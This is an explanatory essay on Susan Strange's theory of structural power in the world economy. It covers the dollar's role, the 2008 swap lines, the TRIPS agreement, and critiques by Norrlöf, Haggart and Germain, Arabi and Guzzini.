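# Structural power over the global economy and AI, and whether formal measures can detect it

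## What did Susan Strange mean by structural power?

Structural power is the power to shape the arrangements within which others must act. Susan Strange (1923–1998), a British scholar of the world economy, gave the term this meaning in the 1980s. She contrasted it with relational power, the more familiar kind, which A has over B when A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. She argued that structural power had come to matter far more than relational power in the competition among states and among firms, and that most of her colleagues were not looking for it.

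Strange trained as an economist and worked as a journalist, for a time as White House correspondent of the *Observer*, before she moved into research. Gwynn recounts in *Trade as a Secondary Structure* that she co-founded the British International Studies Association in 1974 and was the first woman to hold the chair of International Relations at the London School of Economics, from 1978 to 1988. Her field was international political economy, the study of how political authority and markets act on each other across borders. It grew up in a gap between disciplines, because economists had mostly left power out of their theories, political scientists studied it inside single countries, and students of international relations concentrated on war and peace. Strange (1988) set out her theory at full length in *States and Markets*. She defined the field's subject as the arrangements that affect global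 production, exchange and distribution, together with the mix of values they reflect. She added that these arrangements were the result of human decisions rather than God or blind chance, so one can ask who made the decisions and what they gained.

### Two kinds of power

Strange took her account of relational power from the textbooks of the realist school, which treats world politics as a contest between states. Her usual example was Germany in 1940, which made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory. She defined structural power as "the power to shape and determine the structures" of the world economy, in which governments, firms and professional people elsewhere must then work. She also described it more briefly as "the power to decide how things shall be done".

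Strange illustrated the difference with the example of a man and a woman. Saying that the man has power over the woman because he can knock her down describes only relational power. In a male-dominated society, he also has structural power through his social status, legal rights and control of the family's money, so he need not even threaten her.

The grain trade was an international example. The United States had shaped how the world trades wheat and maize, including the use of futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. The Soviet Union took no orders from Washington, yet it accepted these practices when it bought grain. Nobody had to press Moscow in the way Germany had pressed Sweden, because buying grain meant using the existing market and following its rules.

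According to Strange, all forms of structural power let the holder "change the range of choices open to others" without seeming to push them towards any one choice. The holder can add an option, as when a futures market lets a grain buyer protect against price swings, or make some options costlier or riskier so that fewer people choose them.

Strange illustrated this with parents who promise a boy a bicycle if he studies hard. He may still go out and play, but the promise makes studying more attractive. Strange counted this as structural power over the family budget. Yet the promise alone also fits her definition of relational power, since it gets the boy to do something he would not otherwise do. The structural part is the parents' control of the money, which he has to take as given and which makes their promise worth listening to. The two kinds of power therefore seem best understood as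 two levels of one situation. At one level, a party presses or persuades another, and at the other, the surrounding arrangements determine how effective this is. Strange came close to saying this when she wrote that each party's power in a relationship is greater or smaller if one of them also determines the structure around it.

Relational power can also build a structure. In both world wars, British and American patrols stopped neutral merchant ships and seized any whose master could not produce a "navicert", a document showing that the Allies had authorised the voyage and that the cargo was not bound for the enemy. Each seizure was an exercise of relational power. After a while traders conformed to the rules, and the patrols had created what Strange called a "highly partial" security structure, in which neutral ships could trade on the Allies' terms. Although their strength at sea had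 not declined, the two governments dismantled the structure after the fighting ended because they no longer wanted it.

### The quarrel about American decline

This distinction between losing power and ceasing to use it in a certain way was central to the dispute that produced the theory. By the mid-1980s many American scholars believed that their country was losing its hegemony, the dominance that had let it set the rules of the world economy after 1945. They believed this because the American share of world output and exports had fallen since the 1950s, the country ran persistent external deficits, and it had stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971.

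Gwynn sorts Strange's opponents into two groups. Realists such as Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner linked American decline to the decay of international regimes, the sets of principles, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge. Liberals, above all Robert Keohane, asked how states could keep cooperating without American leadership. Few scholars disputed the decline, and Russett (1985) wrote in *The Mysterious Case of Vanishing Hegemony* that Strange's work had the only strong emphasis on the continuity of American power he had been able to find. He also pointed out that even Keohane, who argued that regimes need not decay as fast as the power behind them, kept writing of "a post-hegemony world".

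In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony* (1987), Strange disputed the assumptions that the United States had lost power and that this loss explained the disorder of the world economy. Some steps in her argument are stronger than others.

Strange began with what should count as power. According to *Strangely inspired* (Haggart and Germain, 2025), she accepted that the American government's direct relational power to achieve its objectives appeared to be weakening. She distinguished this from the structural power of American regulators, ideas and firms, which an observer would miss by watching only whether Washington wins its arguments with other governments.

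Strange located structural power in four structures: security, production, finance and knowledge. Whoever controls them sets the terms on which everyone else deals, so anyone who claims that a hegemon has fallen has to show that it lost control of them.

Then she claimed that the United States remained dominant in all four. Her argument about finance is the most striking because it uses her opponents' evidence against them. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Can you guess the source?* (2011), Strange wrote that running a deficit for a quarter of a century "with impunity" indicates American power, not weakness. Most countries that buy more abroad than they sell must eventually find foreign money to pay for it. The United States paid in dollars, which it could create and which others could not refuse without consequences they found unacceptable. On this reading, the end of gold convertibility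 enlarged an American privilege, since it removed a limit on how many dollars the government could issue. In *The Future of the American Empire* (1988), she added that foreign central banks had spent roughly $140 billion in a single year to support the dollar's exchange value, and that Japanese and other foreign investors had financed most of the American budget deficit. She doubted that an empire able to command such resources was in decline.

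A deficit alone doesn't show whether a country has structural power, since a country whose lenders are about to abandon it can run one too. Whether the United States can run deficits with impunity depends on how much other countries would lose if they stopped accepting dollars.

Strange argued that American production should be measured by the output of firms headquartered in the United States, wherever their factories were, rather than by output within American borders. Milner and Snyder (1988), in *Lost Hegemony?*, replied that she gave no number for this and had misread the table she relied on. Their correction does not affect her argument about the dollar, which does not depend on that table.

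Finally, Strange argued that if American power was intact, its loss could not explain why the world economy had become so unstable. She blamed American policy, which she called "inconsistent, fickle, and unpredictable". She traced the inconsistency to the constitutional separation of powers, the need for coalitions of interest groups to support policy, and a habit of sudden reversals. A year later, in *States and Markets*, she wrote that Americans may have changed their minds about how to use their structural power but had not lost it.

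Strange also explained why the "myth" of American decline appealed to American academics. *Susan Strange's Work*, an annotated bibliography by May, Germain and Spence, singles out the most cynical part of her explanation, which is that belief in decline spared Americans responsibility for their effect on everyone else. She may be right about that, but it has no bearing on whether the belief was true.

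If its premises hold, Strange's argument refutes the claim that American hegemony was over. It is much weaker against the claim that hegemony was shrinking, because a state can dominate all four structures by a narrower margin than before. Milner and Snyder noted in their reply that one could accept the decline and still find America larger, relative to its competitors, than Britain had been at its peak. Settling whether structural power had fallen would require measuring it at two dates.

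### Four faces of a pyramid

Strange developed the idea of the four structures in stages. According to May and colleagues, she first listed them in 1984, only to sort the changes of the previous twenty-five years, and turned them into an account of power a year later in an article on protectionism. In *States and Markets* she described them as the four triangular faces of a pyramid. She asked readers to imagine the pyramid in transparent plastic, with particular dealings between states, firms and people going on inside as if on a stage. Each face touches the other three and helps to hold them up.

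Strange pictured the sources of power as faces of a pyramid, which she wanted balanced on one of its points so that no face would look like a permanent base. She was replying to rival theories that put one source of power beneath all the others. She compared the view of Robert Cox, a Canadian theorist, to a layer cake with production at the bottom, the state in the middle and world order on top. Realists put military force at the bottom. She conceded to them that force prevails in the last resort, but most relationships never get that far, and in those force is one consideration among several.

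Strange's main illustration was Marshall Aid, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe. In 1948 the United States had stronger conventional forces than any European power except the Soviet Union, and it alone had atomic weapons. Strange argued that weapons could not by themselves have restarted the economies of Western Europe. The United States could also supply food and machinery, and lend dollars, which everyone accepted. Many people abroad also believed that it meant to build a better post-war world for others as well as for itself. Its power over the countries that took the aid came from all of these together.

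Strange claimed that the same four sources of power exist in a family or a remote village. She treated trade, energy, transport and other common subjects in books on the world economy as secondary structures, which the main four shape.

Strange denied that any one structure is always more important than the others, but her view allows one to matter most in a given period. She thought disruptions in finance had caused most of the upheavals between 1959 and 1984. Haggart and Germain give knowledge a privileged place today, arguing that control of data and intellectual property now confers authority in finance, production and security. This revises her model, though like her they expect the relative importance of the structures to change over time.

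### Bargains, markets and who benefits

The pyramid shows where to look for power but is little help in analysing a particular case. For particular cases, Strange relied on bargains, the explicit or tacit settlements that fix the rules of a structure. She had already touched on the history of bargains in *What is Economic Power, and Who Has It?*, an article that grew out of a 1973 conference paper. She advised analysts to find the key bargains in a situation and then judge which of them might give way, because a change in a key bargain changes the choices open to everyone involved.

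The first bargain to look for is usually the one between authority and the market. Strange insisted that markets never run on their own, because they play a large part in an economy only where those in power allow it. Medieval kings, for example, licensed trade fairs and often kept order at them, while the merchants paid tax and made their profits. The authority need not be a state. At Wimbledon, the tennis association sets the ticket prices, decides how players qualify and keeps some seats for its members. If it kept too many seats or shut out too many good players, the public would stay away and the bargain would fail. Strange later regretted giving the state such prominence, and Haggart and Germain report that she suggested *Markets and Authorities* would have been a more accurate title for the book.

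Most real cases involve several bargains that depend on one another. In the 1960s the seven biggest oil companies had an understanding among themselves that kept their cartel working. They also had concessions from the governments on whose land they drilled, and a settlement with the United States government that left their large profits effectively free of tax as long as they spent them looking for more oil. The arrangement held until demand grew very fast and the producing countries, long dissatisfied with their share, acted with more resolve than the other parties had expected.

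Strange asked of any such settlement, "Who benefits, who loses?" She counted security, freedom and justice as benefits alongside wealth. In her account, every society provides some mixture of the four, and power determines the proportions. She opened the book with a fable of three lifeboats that land on different parts of one island. A ship's officer organises his party for defence, a group of students founds a commune, and the third group sets up a market with nails for money. Each group puts a different value first, and if they meet, the strongest may try to impose its own mixture on the others.

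Strange's main complaint against the study of regimes was that scholars could describe a regime's rules in detail without asking whose power the rules reflected. They tended to assume that any regime was better than none, and they neglected matters on which governments had agreed no rules. Strange considered keeping an issue off the agenda a use of power too. But structural power meant more to her than setting agendas and designing regimes, because many of the constraints on a grain buyer or a borrower were never discussed at a conference of governments.

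### The missing definition of "structure"

Haggart and Germain observe that Strange "nowhere defines" a structure, although she wrote about structural power repeatedly in the last decade or so of her career. She did describe the individual structures. Production, for example, was "the sum of all the arrangements determining what is produced", as well as who makes it, who receives it, by what methods and on what terms.

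Haggart and Germain draw a working definition from such descriptions. A structure is "a set of institutional arrangements which bound an arena of activity" to a certain logic and pattern of decision-making, and so define how people normally pursue that activity. For example, commercial banks expect the central bank to rescue them in a crisis, and in return they heed its warnings in ordinary times. Neither side can make the promise explicit, because a bank that was sure of rescue might take any risk it liked. The understanding still governs how banks behave, and it is part of the finance structure, along with laws, currencies and lending habits.

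The definition is usable, but it doesn't clearly separate the structures. A drug patent, for example, belongs to both production and knowledge, because it decides who may make a medicine and who may use the knowledge behind it. Strange would probably have accepted this overlap, since she pictured the structures as the touching faces of a pyramid. But anyone who wants to measure a country's power in each structure and add up the results will have to decide where to count the patent.

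A second, deeper difficulty is that the working definition doesn't require anyone to be in charge of a structure. Strange, by contrast, defines structural power as a power to shape and determine, which suggests that someone does the shaping. Her later definition of power in general, which Gwynn quotes from *The Retreat of the State* (1996), also suggests this. There she defines power as the ability of a person or group to affect outcomes so that "their preferences take precedence over the preferences of others". An arrangement has no preferences, and Stefano Guzzini, a theorist of international relations, challenged accounts like hers by asking whether it can still exercise power over the people inside it.

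## How does control of security, production, finance and knowledge shape what others can do?

Strange's four structures affect the people inside them in broadly the same way. One party controls something that others badly need, such as protection, jobs, credit or a medicine, and supplies it on certain terms. The others can refuse those terms, but then they must do without or accept a worse substitute. The controlling party's power depends on how much the others would lose by refusing, which varies greatly between the structures and between the parties inside each one.

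### Security

Strange writes in *States and Markets*, as quoted by Gwynn, that power over the security structure belongs to those who can threaten or preserve other people's safety, especially from violence. A protector seldom has to threaten its allies, because they know it could reduce its protection. They therefore consider its wishes in matters that have little to do with defence, including what their firms sell and to whom.

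One of Strange's examples was American restrictions on trade with the Soviet Union and its allies. From 1950, officials from the United States and its West European allies met in Paris, in a committee known as CoCom, to agree on common lists of goods that their firms could not sell to the Soviet bloc. The terms suited Washington better than its allies, because West European firms had more business to lose in the East. To press the allies to comply, Congress threatened in the 1951 Battle Act to end American aid to any country that knowingly allowed strategic goods to be shipped to the bloc.

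The threat to cut off aid was relational power. The allies also had to take as given their reliance on American forces, for which they had no substitute, so even licensing a machine tool for export became a question about the alliance. They still had some freedom to act, since presidents preferred granting exceptions under the Act to punishing an ally. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China. Other allies followed, and the United States went on protecting them all. Keeping Western Europe out of Soviet hands served American interests, and the United States could not withdraw protection over an export dispute without harming those interests.

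### Production

Power in the production structure lies with those who decide what to make, where to make it and whom to employ. For most manufactured goods, the managers of firms make these decisions. A firm with plants in several countries can choose among governments and workforces that cannot move.

In the 1930s the American electronics company RCA made radios in Camden, New Jersey. It opened plants in Bloomington, Indiana, in 1940, Memphis in 1966 and Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, at the end of that decade, each time looking for cheaper labour and weaker unions. Once RCA had shown that it would move, workers who held out for better pay risked losing the next product line, even though the company gave no orders to the towns it left. Governments had helped make moving abroad an option. From 1965 Mexico let foreign firms import parts duty-free if they exported the finished goods, and the United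 States charged duty only on the value added abroad.

Governments have to bargain with such firms too. According to Gwynn, Strange pointed out that cross-border trade increasingly took place inside transnational companies, and that this kind of production required complex negotiations over taxes, unions, transport and markets. A government that refuses a firm's terms may lose the factory to a neighbouring country, unless its own country has something the firm cannot find elsewhere, such as oil or a very large home market.

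Relocating production moves jobs but not necessarily control. Milner and Snyder complained that Strange gave no figure for the worldwide output of American firms. Schwartz (2019), in *American hegemony*, gives a related figure, their share of profits. He added up the profits of the 3,795 firms that appeared on the annual *Forbes* lists of the world's 2,000 largest companies between 2006 and 2018. American firms took 33.9% of the total, while the United States accounted for 23.3% of world output in 2016. Firms from mainland China took 10.6%, against 14.1% of world output. Profit is not the same as control, but the gap supports Strange's view that counting factories would understate the American position.

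### Finance and the swap lines of 2008

Strange cared about credit because it gives people purchasing power they have not yet earned. Whoever controls the supply of credit affects who can build a factory, import food or survive a bad year.

Whenever a commercial bank lends, it creates credit by adding the sum to the borrower's account. Schwartz calls this inside money. If the assets behind its loans lose value, the bank still owes its depositors the full amount. In a general panic, only the state can cover the shortfall, with outside money that its central bank creates. But a central bank can create only its own currency, and by 2008 European banks had bought roughly $1.1 trillion of dollar assets, financed largely with short-term dollar borrowing.

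When lenders stopped renewing those loans, euro-area banks still owed dollars, and the European Central Bank could create only euros. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, provided dollars through swap lines. It sold dollars to another central bank for that bank's currency, and the two agreed to reverse the exchange at the same rate on a set date, at most about three months later. The other central bank paid interest and lent the dollars to commercial banks in its territory. If a commercial bank failed to repay, the other central bank bore the loss, and the Fed still got its dollars back.

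The Fed opened the first dollar swap lines in December 2007, to the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008, fourteen central banks had one. Most of them served rich countries, and the Fed had removed the limits on drawing for the euro area, Switzerland, Britain and Japan. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore could each draw up to $30 billion. China, India, Russia and Indonesia had no line, and neither did any country in Africa or the Middle East. Commercial banks could not draw on the lines directly.

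The amount outstanding on all the lines peaked at a little over $580 billion in December 2008. Schwartz gives roughly $600 billion for the European, British and Swiss central banks alone between March and October, perhaps because he is counting what they received over the period rather than what they owed on one day. He puts the gross flow from 2007 to 2010 at about $10 trillion, which is far larger because banks renewed short loans many times.

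A central bank without a swap line from the Fed could spend its dollar reserves, let its currency fall or borrow from the International Monetary Fund, which attaches conditions to its loans. Although nobody had ordered banks in Seoul or Frankfurt to deal in dollars, the swap lines made it less risky for them to borrow dollars, because their central banks could get more in a panic. Schwartz argues that this access encourages foreign banks to build up their dollar business, which makes them depend on the Fed again in the next crisis.

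Hardie and Maxfield, whose objection Schwartz discusses, read the episode as a sign of American weakness. They argue that the Fed had no real choice, because it could not save American banks without saving European ones. Schwartz replies that the Fed could rescue Europe, but Europe could not rescue the United States. Each side seems right about a different set of countries. The Fed had little choice about the euro area, whose banks were entangled with American ones. It had far more choice about India or Indonesia, and there its decisions about who could draw gave it power.

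Countries that dislike this dependence have looked for ways around it. The British Academy's *The Hollow Dollar* lists alternative payment systems and trade settlement in local currencies among the responses of China, Russia and India. It describes the resulting shift as gradual and partial, and says it may not end the dollar's supremacy. This is roughly what one would expect if leaving the dollar is expensive and each country has to bear the expense before enough others have joined it.

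### Knowledge and the TRIPS agreement

Strange's knowledge structure covers what people believe, what they know, and the channels that carry beliefs and knowledge. Haggart and Germain quote her as saying that communication "always involves including some people and excluding others". Excluding people from knowledge is harder than excluding them from a factory or a loan, because anyone who learns a formula can use it without taking it away from its owner. Schwartz points out that firms can sell such goods profitably only if the law stops others from copying them. A firm that sells abroad needs foreign law to do the same.

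The 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) created the first globally enforceable intellectual property rights. The United States had been trying to export its stricter intellectual property rules since the trade talks of the 1970s, and Haggart and Germain describe TRIPS as its key demand for joining the new World Trade Organization (WTO). Members had to offer patents of at least twenty years in almost every field of technology, and the WTO could authorise trade sanctions against a member that broke the rules and refused to comply.

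Under a 1970 law, India granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so an Indian firm could sell a cheap copy of a new drug if it found another way to make it. TRIPS required India to allow patents on medicines themselves by 2005. Indian companies lost the option of selling such copies of newly patented drugs without any foreign government telling them to stop making a particular pill. They now had to get a licence, challenge the patent or wait for it to expire. To keep the old law, India would have had to stay outside the WTO and risk its access to foreign markets for everything else it sold. TRIPS left governments some room, including a right to license a patented medicine without the owner's consent under certain conditions.

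Schwartz describes compliance with such treaties as ranging from willing cooperation to coercion, with more coercion where fewer local firms benefit from the rules. Swiss companies, for example, made 18.1% of the medicine and biotechnology profits in his sample of large firms, so Switzerland had its own reasons to want strong patents. Support from countries like Switzerland made the American position easier to enforce elsewhere.

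Beliefs are harder to trace than patents. Schwartz gives three reasons why the Fed's rescue of foreign banks met so little challenge. Two concern interests, since the American and European banking systems could only be saved together and the European Central Bank did not want either to collapse. The third is that many of the officials and bankers involved had worked at the same New York and London investment banks and shared an outlook. He also cites research on American doctoral programmes in economics, which trained foreign students in a version of the subject that left out unorthodox answers to policy problems.

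This kind of influence is hard to distinguish from honest agreement, since a graduate may hold the view she was taught because the evidence supports it. Strange's own position on this was not secure. Revell (2006), in *Supplement to States and Markets*, argues that treating knowledge as a source of power undermined many of her assumptions about science, technology and ideology, which came from a tradition that left power out of its account of knowledge.

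### Trade as a secondary structure

TRIPS was part of a trade negotiation. Strange ranked trade as secondary to the four main structures of security, production, finance and knowledge because she saw it as a network of bargains, partly economic and partly political. In her view, the stronger party usually got the better terms, and its strength came from those four structures.

Gwynn describes how each of the four structures affects trade. Alliances and conflicts bring trading partners together or drive them apart. In 1943, for instance, Britain, which relied on American supplies to fight the war, made concessions that the United States considered necessary for its post-war trade policy. Short product lives push companies to seek wider markets before the next model arrives. The availability of international credit affects how much countries can buy from one another, and new technology changes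 what they can sell. Strange concluded that no general theory could explain all trade, because the mixture of influences differs between sectors.

A secondary structure such as trade can reshape a primary one, which complicates the ranking between them. TRIPS, for example, was a trade agreement that changed the rules governing knowledge. Strange could answer that the United States won that agreement because access to its market was so valuable, so the power still came from production and finance. But this would show only that the power did not originate in trade, and a trade treaty, once it exists, can shape a primary structure for decades.

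### How the dollar and intellectual property support each other

Schwartz gives the most detailed account of how an advantage in one structure leads to an advantage in another. He examines the American deficits that Strange saw as a sign of power, and asks why foreigners keep accepting dollars. Between 1992 and 2017, the American current account deficit (roughly, what the country spent abroad minus what it earned there) totaled $10.2 trillion, about half of all the world's deficits.

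His explanation begins with the countries on the other side of those deals, such as Japan, China and Germany. They industrialised late and held down household spending to free money for investment, and the institutions they built to do this have lasted. Household consumption averaged 48% of national output in the twelve largest surplus countries, compared with 63% in the twelve largest deficit countries. Firms in the surplus countries therefore need foreign customers, above all American ones, who pay in dollars.

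The exporters deposit these dollars with their local banks. Changing them all into yen or euros would push up the exporter's currency and make its goods more expensive abroad, so the banks lend out the dollars instead. Foreign borrowers then have to earn dollars to repay the loans. At each step more people acquire debts and assets in dollars, and the banks that take and lend these dollars come to rely on the Fed in a crisis. The dollar's share of banks' cross-border liabilities never fell below 49% in this period, and in 2017 it was 57%.

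This explains how foreigners get dollars but not why they are willing to keep them. Schwartz argues that dollar assets hold their value because American firms are unusually profitable, and that the most profitable ones depend on patents, copyright and brands. The table gives his figures for the share of each industry's profits within the *Forbes* sample that went to firms from three countries between 2005 and 2017.

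| Industry | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks | 4.7% | 30.7% | 34.5% |
| Chemicals | 26.9% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| Medicines and biotechnology | 48.3% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Technology hardware | 73.8% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Software | 70.5% | 5.3% | 0.4% |

The two halves reinforce each other. Treaties such as TRIPS protect the profits, the profits support the price of American shares, and foreign investors with dollars to invest buy those shares. Their willingness to hold dollar assets lets Americans borrow cheaply and invest abroad at higher returns. Schwartz also links these firms to the security structure, because American military research paid for much of the technology they sell, including satellite positioning and touchscreens. Lapavitsas describes a similar link between production and finance in *A Topography of the New Dollar Imperialism*. Multinational firms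 need finance, and the global supply of finance depends on the supply of dollars.

The first half of Schwartz's account seems better supported than the second. Bank records show directly who lends in dollars. The profit figures show that American firms do best where intellectual property matters most, but not how much of this is due to patent law rather than a huge home market or large scale. Foreigners also hold a great deal of American government debt, and its safety depends only loosely on the profits of Microsoft or Pfizer. Schwartz answers that confidence in public debt rests on the growth of the whole American economy, which is plausible but gives intellectual property a smaller role.

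### Norrlöf's objection

Schwartz's account offers an explanation of how the four structures affect one another. Strange said that they constantly do, but according to Carla Norrlöf, another scholar of international money, Strange never explained convincingly how. Haggart and Germain report that Norrlöf also found Strange's benchmarks vague and thought her classification of currencies could not separate political characteristics from economic ones. In *Dollar Hegemony* (2014), Norrlöf instead assessed every country's monetary capabilities and currency influence, then asked how the capabilities turn into influence.

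The objection is serious because, without an account of how the structures interact, the theory fits any outcome. Whether or not an advantage in production brings power in finance, the result can be attributed to the influence of one structure on another. Japan is a good test because its cumulative surplus between 1992 and 2017 was the largest of any country, yet its banks do most of their foreign business in dollars. Strange's pyramid doesn't explain why success in production failed to make the yen a rival to the dollar. Schwartz's mechanism does, because the restraint on Japanese spending that produced the surplus also kept Japan's exporters dependent on customers who paid in dollars.

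This is a good reply to Norrlöf on the dollar and intellectual property. It doesn't give a general rule for other pairs of structures, and Schwartz doesn't claim that it does.

In *Structural Power and International Regimes*, Gwynn examines structural power through international law and institutions. She argues that structures constrain people and reflect the strength of those who built them, but also create new capabilities, sometimes for weaker parties. In 2001, for example, developing countries used their WTO membership to win a declaration confirming their right to license patented medicines, which gave them some say over how the TRIPS rules they had to follow were applied. Her argument corrects Strange's low opinion of international organisations, but it doesn't explain when an advantage will carry over and when it won't.

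### Should knowledge come first?

Haggart and Germain reply to Norrlöf by dividing Strange's knowledge structure in two. Knowledge-regulation is the power to control who may create, pass on and use knowledge, as a patent office does. Knowledge-legitimation is the power to determine what counts as valuable knowledge and who counts as an expert, as when a city trusts a data company over its own planners on where to run buses.

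This second power helps explain why they rank knowledge above the other structures, since the people who count as experts help set the aims of banks, factories and armies. They call this process "interpolation" and present it as the missing link between the structures. They see the dominant belief today as "dataism", the idea that digital data can measure human behaviour objectively. On this view, skill in analysing data qualifies a firm to enter medicine or finance.

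Analysts using this method look for the key bargains and ask who benefits, as Strange did. They also list all the actors connected to a bargain, including those left out of it, and trace its effects into the other structures.

In the late twentieth century, state bodies settled most of the terms of finance. One was the Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on common rules for banks. Haggart and Germain argue that private firms, including PayPal, Meta and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, are now setting the ground rules for digital money. They present this as a sketch rather than detailed research, and the Meta example counts against them. Meta had the data and the engineers but still needed governments' permission for its planned currency, first called Libra and later Diem, and it gave up the project in 2022 after regulators in the United States and Europe resisted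 it.

The distinction between regulating and legitimating knowledge is useful, because people can respect a patent without regarding its owner as an authority on anything. The case for putting knowledge first is weaker, because all lasting authority needs some acceptance. If legitimacy belongs to the knowledge structure, then knowledge underlies every other kind of power by definition, and this would be as true of a medieval king as of a software company. The 2008 financial crisis also counts against the claim that knowledge always comes first, since the European Central Bank had much the same expertise and standing as the Fed but could not create dollars.

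A summary in *The 2010's*, part of an online bibliography of writing on Strange, reverses the order and describes the knowledge structure as serving production and finance. Both views may hold in different periods, but then Haggart and Germain need a way to tell when one structure has overtaken another. Norrlöf's complaint about benchmarks applies here too.

### Everyday consent

Schwartz doubts that the American arrangement will last indefinitely. The deficits that spread dollars around the world also eroded manufacturing employment in the United States, and he thinks this produced part of the anger behind Donald Trump's election in 2016. He argued in an interview with Phenomenal World (2026) that empires have historically required cooperation. If so, structural power abroad can weaken because people at home stop cooperating.

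Arabi (2025), in *Susan Strange meets the everyday*, builds a theory on this possibility. He argues that a government can sustain a policy with effects abroad only while enough ordinary people regard it as legitimate, and that they judge this more from daily experience than from official speeches. Most discontent never reaches ministers, because it first has to pass three filters, which Arabi calls selectivities: whose experience those in power notice, which story about it prevails in public, and which responses fit the government's strategy.

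Arabi's example of the production structure is Pennsylvania, which lost nearly 400,000 manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2024, close to half the total. He relies on Lainey Newman and Theda Skocpol's interviews with more than fifty blue-collar workers in the west of the state. Social life there had once centred on the union hall, but much of it had moved to gun clubs and other conservative gatherings, and many former Democrats now voted Republican. Another researcher, Lillian Rubin, had heard similar bitterness from working-class Americans around 1990. Arabi argues that it took so long to matter because easy credit softened the loss of good jobs until the housing market collapsed. When Trump announced tariffs on countries throughout the world in April 2025, he brought on stage a former car worker, who described the plants he had seen close.

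Arabi makes a good case that consent at home matters, but his filters are better at explaining the outcome afterwards than at predicting it. He concedes that nobody may notice the turning point until it has passed. Joe Biden's government responded to the same grievances with large investments in American manufacturing, so the experience of closed factories cannot by itself explain the choice of tariffs. Arabi also leaves open whether the tariffs have reduced American structural power or only changed how Washington uses it, and he suspects that everyday life has the least influence on the security structure.

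Everyday work inside the banks that Schwartz studies sustains structural power. Staff deal in dollars because their colleagues and customers do, and they learn the habits of New York and London as part of the job. A loan officer in Frankfurt who writes a contract in dollars because her client expects it helps keep the dollar central, even if she has never thought about American power.

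## Does structural power need someone who holds it?

No one in Washington told the loan officer in Frankfurt or her client to use dollars. Yet the client must earn dollars to repay the loan, and he may have to pay more if American interest rates rise. It is not obvious that anyone is exercising power over him. Strange would probably still have called this structural power, and Guzzini wanted to know what the term could mean in such a case.

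Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, found three meanings of the term in the work of Strange and her contemporaries. The first, which he calls indirect institutional power, is a party's ability to change the rules under which others deal with it to get better results later. The second is the unintended effects that a strong party's conduct has on everyone else. The third is the impersonal effects of an arrangement, meaning advantages and constraints that no particular agent produces.

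Guzzini's *Curriculum vitae* lists Strange, whom he criticised, and the political theorist Steven Lukes as his doctoral supervisors. In his article, he examined whether each meaning of structural power is coherent and did not try to measure anyone's power. He held that facts can count against a theory but not against a concept, which one can only check for consistency with the theory that uses it.

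The world's use of the dollar is a good test case, because all three descriptions are partly true of it.

### The dollar as an American choice

In July 1944, forty-four governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on monetary rules for the post-war world. John Maynard Keynes had proposed, on Britain's behalf, a new international currency called the bancor and charges on countries that ran large surpluses. The United States expected to run large surpluses and wanted neither. It obtained rules under which other countries fixed their currencies against gold or the dollar, and it promised to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. The United States owned more than half of the world's official gold, so these rules made its reserves more useful.

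Krasner, one of Strange's opponents in the debate over American decline, called this kind of conduct meta-power. In *Structural Conflict* (1985), which Guzzini quotes, he defined it as "the ability to change the rules of the game" and distinguished it from relational power, which a state uses within a given set of rules. Du Plessis, in *The Changing Position of the State and State Power in Global Affairs*, traces the distinction to the sociologist Tom Baumgartner and his colleagues.

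Krasner applied the term to poor countries. In the 1970s they campaigned at the United Nations for a New International Economic Order, in which governments rather than markets would settle more questions of trade and investment. They had little to bargain with under the existing rules but held a majority of votes in many UN bodies, so it made sense to use those votes to try to change the rules.

Guzzini argues that meta-power fits into a theory of choosing agents, which explains events by actors who have goals, compare their options and pick the best. Many realists had adopted this reasoning from economics by the 1980s, and Guzzini's article is mainly an argument with these "neorealists". He uses the work of David Baldwin, a political scientist who insisted that no resource gives power by itself. For example, a gun gives a robber no power over a victim who already intends to die. Since the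 value of a resource depends on the situation, an agent can become more powerful by acquiring more of the resource or by changing the situation so that its existing resources give it more power. Krasner used the term meta-power for changing the situation. This requires no new assumptions about the agent, who still acts to reach a goal.

On this reading, someone holds the structural power in the dollar order, and historians can look for the holder's decisions in government archives. Such decisions include the American decision in 1971 to stop selling gold and the choice in 2008 of which central banks would get swap lines.

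But Guzzini thinks Krasner's version leaves out too much. Krasner finds power where someone tries to change the rules, as the poor countries did, but not where a state gains from leaving them alone. An analyst who applied this to money would count a Chinese campaign for a rival to the dollar as a use of power, but would find no power at work in the years when everyone used dollars without complaint.

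### The dollar as a by-product of domestic policy

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to stop American inflation, and by 1981 it had let short-term interest rates rise above 19%. Mexico and other Latin American countries had borrowed heavily in dollars at rates that moved with the market. Their interest payments soared, while recession in the rich countries cut their export earnings. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay. The Federal Reserve's legal duties concern American prices and jobs, and it did not intend to impoverish Mexico.

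Guzzini gives a European case of the same type. German reunification led to inflation, and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, raised interest rates to control it. The higher rates helped set off a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira in September 1992, and central banks soon judged it too expensive to defend them. Guzzini notes that critics had long made the same complaint about American management of the dollar, and adds that a country that keeps passing its adjustments on to others can undermine its own position in the long run.

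Guzzini uses Strange mainly to illustrate these unintended effects. He recognises that her idea of power to shape the four structures overlaps with Krasner's meta-power. In his reading, she adds attention to effects that nobody planned and to the many firms and officials whose decisions contribute to them. She wrote of a "transnational empire" based mainly in the United States but with no exact centre. He explains why intention may matter little to the people affected with an image from the scholar Pierre Hassner, in which elephants flatten the grass whether they are fighting or making love.

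A theory of choosing agents cannot count this as power, because it treats power as a causal chain that begins with what A wants and ends with a change in what B does. The Federal Reserve did not want Mexico to default, so the chain never starts. The theory can still explain the default, but only by treating American interest rates as part of Mexico's surroundings, like the weather. Brian Barry, a political philosopher who analysed power in economic terms, used the word luck for outcomes that power does not explain. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), he defined power as the ability to overcome resistance and luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", so in his terms Mexico was unlucky.

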